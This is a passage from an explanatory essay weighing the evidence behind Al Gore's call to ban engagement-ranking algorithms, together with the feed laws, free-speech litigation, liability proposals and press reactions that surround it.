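Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, make the boldest case that ranking isn't the main problem. They simulated a simple social network in which 500 AI agents, with profiles drawn from a survey of American voters, could post, repost and follow each other. About 92% of links stayed within a party, based on an average score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and more partisan agents gained slightly more followers.

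Half of each agent's feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a crude form of engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg's claim that all this happened without a recommendation algorithm isn't quite true. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a cleaner test. In that version, attention spread much more evenly, but the agents were just as segregated by party, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.

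AI agents are a doubtful substitute for people, and they may have absorbed their partisan habits from text about social media. Still, the simulation shows that echo chambers could form without ranking, and the experiments with real users make that believable. Users' choice of accounts is a weaker explanation for outrage, because Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with tweets from accounts that the same people chose to follow. Choice and ranking are also hard to separate over time if algorithms influence whom people follow.

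| Claim | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds amplify outrage | Milli and colleagues: political tweets angrier by 0.75 SD than in a chronological feed | Well supported on Twitter in 2023; lasting effects unknown |
| Feeds raise polarization | Piccardi and colleagues: shifts of 2 to 2.5 degrees out of 100; Gauthier and colleagues: no effect from X's own ranking | Ranking can do it; no proof that existing feeds do |
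| Feeds spread falsehood | Li and Gao: a simulated advantage for low-credibility tweets | Plausible, but thin |
| Feeds pull users into rabbit holes | Hosseinmardi and colleagues: recommendations more moderate than users' own choices | Mostly wrong for YouTube since 2019; open for earlier years |
| Feeds create echo chambers | Gauthier and colleagues and Larooij and Törnberg | Users' own choices probably matter more |

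## What did Gore want done, and how were the speeches received?

Gore mainly wanted a ban, saying in Dubai that the algorithms "really ought to be banned" and calling the situation "an abuse of the public forum". He didn't say which government should act, which kinds of ranking a ban should cover or what companies should use instead. He doesn't appear to have endorsed any bill or detailed rule on the subject, then or since.

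He was slightly more specific after COP28, at the Tech Arena technology event in Stockholm. The technology news site TechInformed reported that he said "Abusive algorithms should be outlawed" and explained that he meant the ones that open up rabbit holes. This would leave other algorithms alone, but it would be hard to turn into law. A regulator would have to prove that a particular algorithm had led people down a rabbit hole, and researchers have mostly failed to find that effect on YouTube since 2019.

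Gore used "artificial insanity" again in Stockholm, and added climate denial and the Flat Earth Society to QAnon as examples. He also talked about children, which he hadn't done in Dubai, asking what gave companies the right to "make young girls suicidal because of a distorted body image" for profit. He called for "a better digital immune system", meaning faster ways to spot manipulation. This would help people resist the feeds without removing them, but he didn't describe how it would work.

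### Democracy, capitalism and the climate

Gore's other remedies in Dubai were much broader. He called for "reforms for both democracy and capitalism" and said that both were possible. In the transcript by Driscoll and colleagues, he had already described some of the economic reforms. He wanted developing countries to have better access to loans, and he criticized gross domestic product, the standard measure of economic growth, for leaving out pollution, the long-term benefits of public spending, the depletion of natural resources and the distribution of income. These reforms might reduce the inequality that he also blames for authoritarian politics, but they wouldn't change social-media feeds. He didn't describe the democratic reforms.

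Gore has never proposed a reform for social media as specific as the one he described for UN climate conferences in the same interview. To end the conferences' consensus rule, he said, countries would have to amend the underlying 1992 treaty, not the rules of a single conference, and submit the proposal six months ahead. He believed Papua New Guinea and Mexico had already proposed such an amendment.

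Gore also called solving climate change a "polysolution", a play on "polycrisis", which means many crises at once. He hoped that if people learned to reason together about the climate, they could do so again about other things. But by his own account, feeds have damaged the shared knowledge that climate action requires.

Gore had earlier presented climate action as the way to repair democracy. In his April 2025 speech, he reversed the order, arguing that the country had to repair its democracy before it could solve the climate crisis. He told Inside Climate News much the same a year later. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because progress on each could help the other.

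### AI constitutions

By 2026 Gore had a more concrete proposal, although it concerned AI models rather than feeds. At HumanX he supported public AI constitutions, in which laboratories state how their models should behave. Worth reported that he wanted other leading laboratories to copy Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic published its current version in January 2026 and uses it in training.

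It isn't clear how much public control Gore wanted. In Worth's account, "public" seems to mean published, since Anthropic wrote its own constitution. *Gore and Topol at HUMANX*, a report from the cryptocurrency press, describes stronger public control, in which private developers would not set the rules alone. According to the same report, the panel didn't explain how anyone would draft or enforce those rules.

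A similar document for a feed would state what the company wants its ranking to achieve. X already publishes its ranking weights but can still change them. Publication is useful because outsiders can see a change and object to it, but it restricts X far less than a ban would.

### What could a ban cover?

Gore's demand in Dubai can't be taken literally, as a ban on every algorithm, because every feed needs some rule for ordering posts. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, has an obvious interest in the matter, but it correctly points out in *Another Bill to Break Free Speech on Social Media Is Here* that chronological feeds use algorithms too. It adds that companies use algorithms to remove violent and pro-terrorism posts.

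Gore probably means engagement-based ranking. If governments banned only that, companies could still show posts newest first, or rank them by quality or by what users say they want to see. Lawmakers would need to define engagement-based ranking carefully, since a company could rename its target "satisfaction" and keep estimating it from clicks. The results might also disappoint Gore, because chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

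A milder rule would let companies keep their ranking algorithms but require them to offer an alternative. The European Union has such a rule for both adults and children, while New York and California restrict personalized feeds only for minors.

| Law | Who is covered | Main rule on feeds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Everyone using the largest platforms in the EU | Platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling | In force; the largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023 |
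| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No personalized feed without a parent's consent | Rules start on 25 January 2027; NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026 |
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | No personalized feed without a parent's consent | A judge refused to block it on 5 August 2026; the companies have gone to an appeals court |

The European rule was therefore already in force when Gore spoke in Dubai. It doesn't require platforms to make the alternative feed the default, so it helps only people who choose that feed, and they may be few. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, only about a quarter of participants were using the chronological feed at the start, although X offered it to everyone. A committed QAnon believer seems especially unlikely to switch.

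The American laws change the default only for children. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) explains that New York's restrictions can exempt search results and feeds based on the accounts a child follows. The state also bars platforms from sending minors notifications about restricted feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission. California's law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September 2026 by signing a law that bars companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features (Law360, *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

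All three laws in the table target personalization rather than ranking by engagement. A feed that showed everyone the day's most-liked posts would probably comply with them because it would use no personal data, even if those posts were the angriest on the platform. The laws address Gore's complaint about rabbit holes, which depend on a feed adjusting to each user. They do less about outrage, where the evidence against the algorithms is strongest.

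### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and technology companies argue that ordering a feed is speech. Their main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority said a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

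The California case depends on that open question. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked Judge Edward Davila to block SB 976, and he refused. Stanciuc reports that he accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to remove posts about self-harm, for instance, involves a moral judgment, but he did not think ranking by predicted interest was expressive. A platform promotes cat videos because its software predicts that the user will watch them, not because the company endorses them. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

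Some legal scholars make a similar argument. *Machine Manipulation*, a student article in the University of Colorado's law review, argues that editing by AI does less than traditional editing to serve the values behind the First Amendment. A human editor can have a view about what readers ought to know, but software that predicts clicks has none, although the people who set its weights may have one.

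Davila's reasoning would help Gore defend a ban, but it weakens his explanation of QAnon. If a feed only reflects what users already want, the interest in conspiracy theories came from them. If the company steers people toward certain ideas, the feed is more to blame, but the steering also looks more like editing, which the Constitution protects. Real feeds do some of both. X's software predicts what each viewer will do, but X also chose to rank some posts lower, such as those from strangers.

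The mirror argument also doesn't address an objection on behalf of users. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Together with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, it told the appeals court that SB 976 violates the rights of teenagers as well as companies. Even if a company says nothing by ranking posts, people wrote those posts, and a teenager may have a right to use a tool that finds them. The California law allows a parent to consent, but the teenager's access then depends on someone else's permission.

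Adults in New York will have to prove their age to keep personalized feeds, according to *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026). Platforms can't insist on government identification, and an executive at one age-checking company told Vielkind that it can check age with a face scan or an email address. NetChoice still considers the checks a burden on adults' speech and privacy.

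Gore's proposed ban for everyone would need no age checks, but it would be harder to defend in court. New York and California can say they are protecting children from compulsive use. Gore wants to stop adults from reaching false conclusions, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that try to influence what adults believe. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that too much regulation of ranking invites government control over the flow of information. Gore worries about autocrats controlling information, so he would presumably take that risk seriously, but he hasn't said how he would guard against it.

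In the California dispute, Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal appeals court in September 2026 to stop enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

### Lawsuits instead of a ban

Congress could also make companies pay for harm without telling them how to rank posts. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025), from the Office of Senator Kelly, describes a Senate bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing and running their recommendation algorithms. The summary compares this duty to that of a manufacturer whose product causes foreseeable harm.

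That resembles Gore's AR-15 comparison, which also treats the algorithm as a dangerous product. But gun makers are an awkward model, because a 2005 federal law protects them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

Others would change Section 230 itself. Stanger, Lanier and Tang argue in *Sunset and Renew* that Congress should repeal it and pass a new version that protects human speech but not "algorithmic virality". Heinkele (2025) argues in a student article for the Cardozo Law Review that pushing content with highly suggestive algorithms isn't a traditional editorial function, a view that would weaken the companies' claim to immunity. NetChoice called the Senate bill a gift to trial lawyers and said it would force companies to choose between keeping users safe and keeping their legal protection.

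One advantage of lawsuits over Gore's proposed ban is that nobody has to decide in advance which algorithms are abusive. But a plaintiff would have to show that a feed caused a particular injury, which is easier to imagine for a child who copied a dangerous video than for a democracy that lost its shared knowledge.

### The reaction to the speeches

The audience in Dubai seems to have enjoyed the pun. Valuetainment's *Al Gore Compares Social Media Platforms to Assault Rifles* reports that Rathi and audience members laughed and that there was applause. Valuetainment is hostile to Gore, but the detail is plausible because it would explain why he immediately said "I'm serious" twice.

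Conservative outlets paid more attention to Gore's comparison of social-media algorithms to AR-15 rifles. The Daily Wire put it in the headline *'The Digital Equivalent Of AR-15s'*, and TheBlaze's *Al Gore just compared social media algorithms to the most absurd thing* ridiculed it. TheBlaze also quoted the "artificial insanity" line, but its hosts mostly mocked Gore's call to reform democracy and capitalism. One of them, Pat Gray, said there was no need to worry about democracy "because we don't have one".

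Valuetainment came closest to accusing Gore of censorship. It linked his proposed ban to efforts at COP28 to limit meat consumption and suggested that he and others at the conference now had their "sights set on social media". It also brought up his past climate predictions, which are irrelevant to whether he is right about feeds.

The most substantial criticism came from a gun-rights site that shares his dislike of social media. Bearing Arms' *Ban-Happy Al Gore Compares Social Media Algorithms to AR-15s* (2023) objects that millions of Americans lawfully own the rifles and only a handful of violent criminals misuse them, whereas a few corporations use their algorithms on hundreds of millions of people. It suggests that fentanyl, arguably a harsher comparison than Gore's, is a better one because algorithms are also addictive and often hidden from the people who consume them.

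Bearing Arms still opposes a ban. It argues that toxic groups would survive one, just as fentanyl remains common despite being illegal, and doubts that the Supreme Court would allow a ban. It also says that the algorithms simply give users more of what they are looking for. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fentanyl comparison. Davila later made a similar argument with his mirror comparison, but drew the opposite legal conclusion.

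Some outlets repeated the rifle line without mocking it. The Christian film-review site Movieguide quoted Gore in *Social Media Algorithms 'Digital Equivalent Of AR-15s'* to support its view that the United States is behind in regulating algorithms. Governing also chose that line as its quotation from the event.

"Artificial insanity" got its most prominent headline a month later, when GZERO Media titled its Davos clip *Al Gore: "Artificial insanity" threatens democracy*. The quotation published with the clip doesn't mention rifles, so the pun stood out more. GZERO left the phrase out of the title of the page for the full television episode, *Al Gore on US elections & climate change*.

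Gore's AR-15 comparison drew most of the attention in December 2023. It probably hurt his case, because it gave critics a reason to argue about guns and made his demand sound more definite than it was. The "artificial insanity" pun was milder and more original, but it doesn't seem to have caught on with scholars or legislators. Lawmakers in New York and California instead talk about "addictive" feeds, which is closer to the fentanyl comparison from Bearing Arms than to anything Gore said in Dubai.
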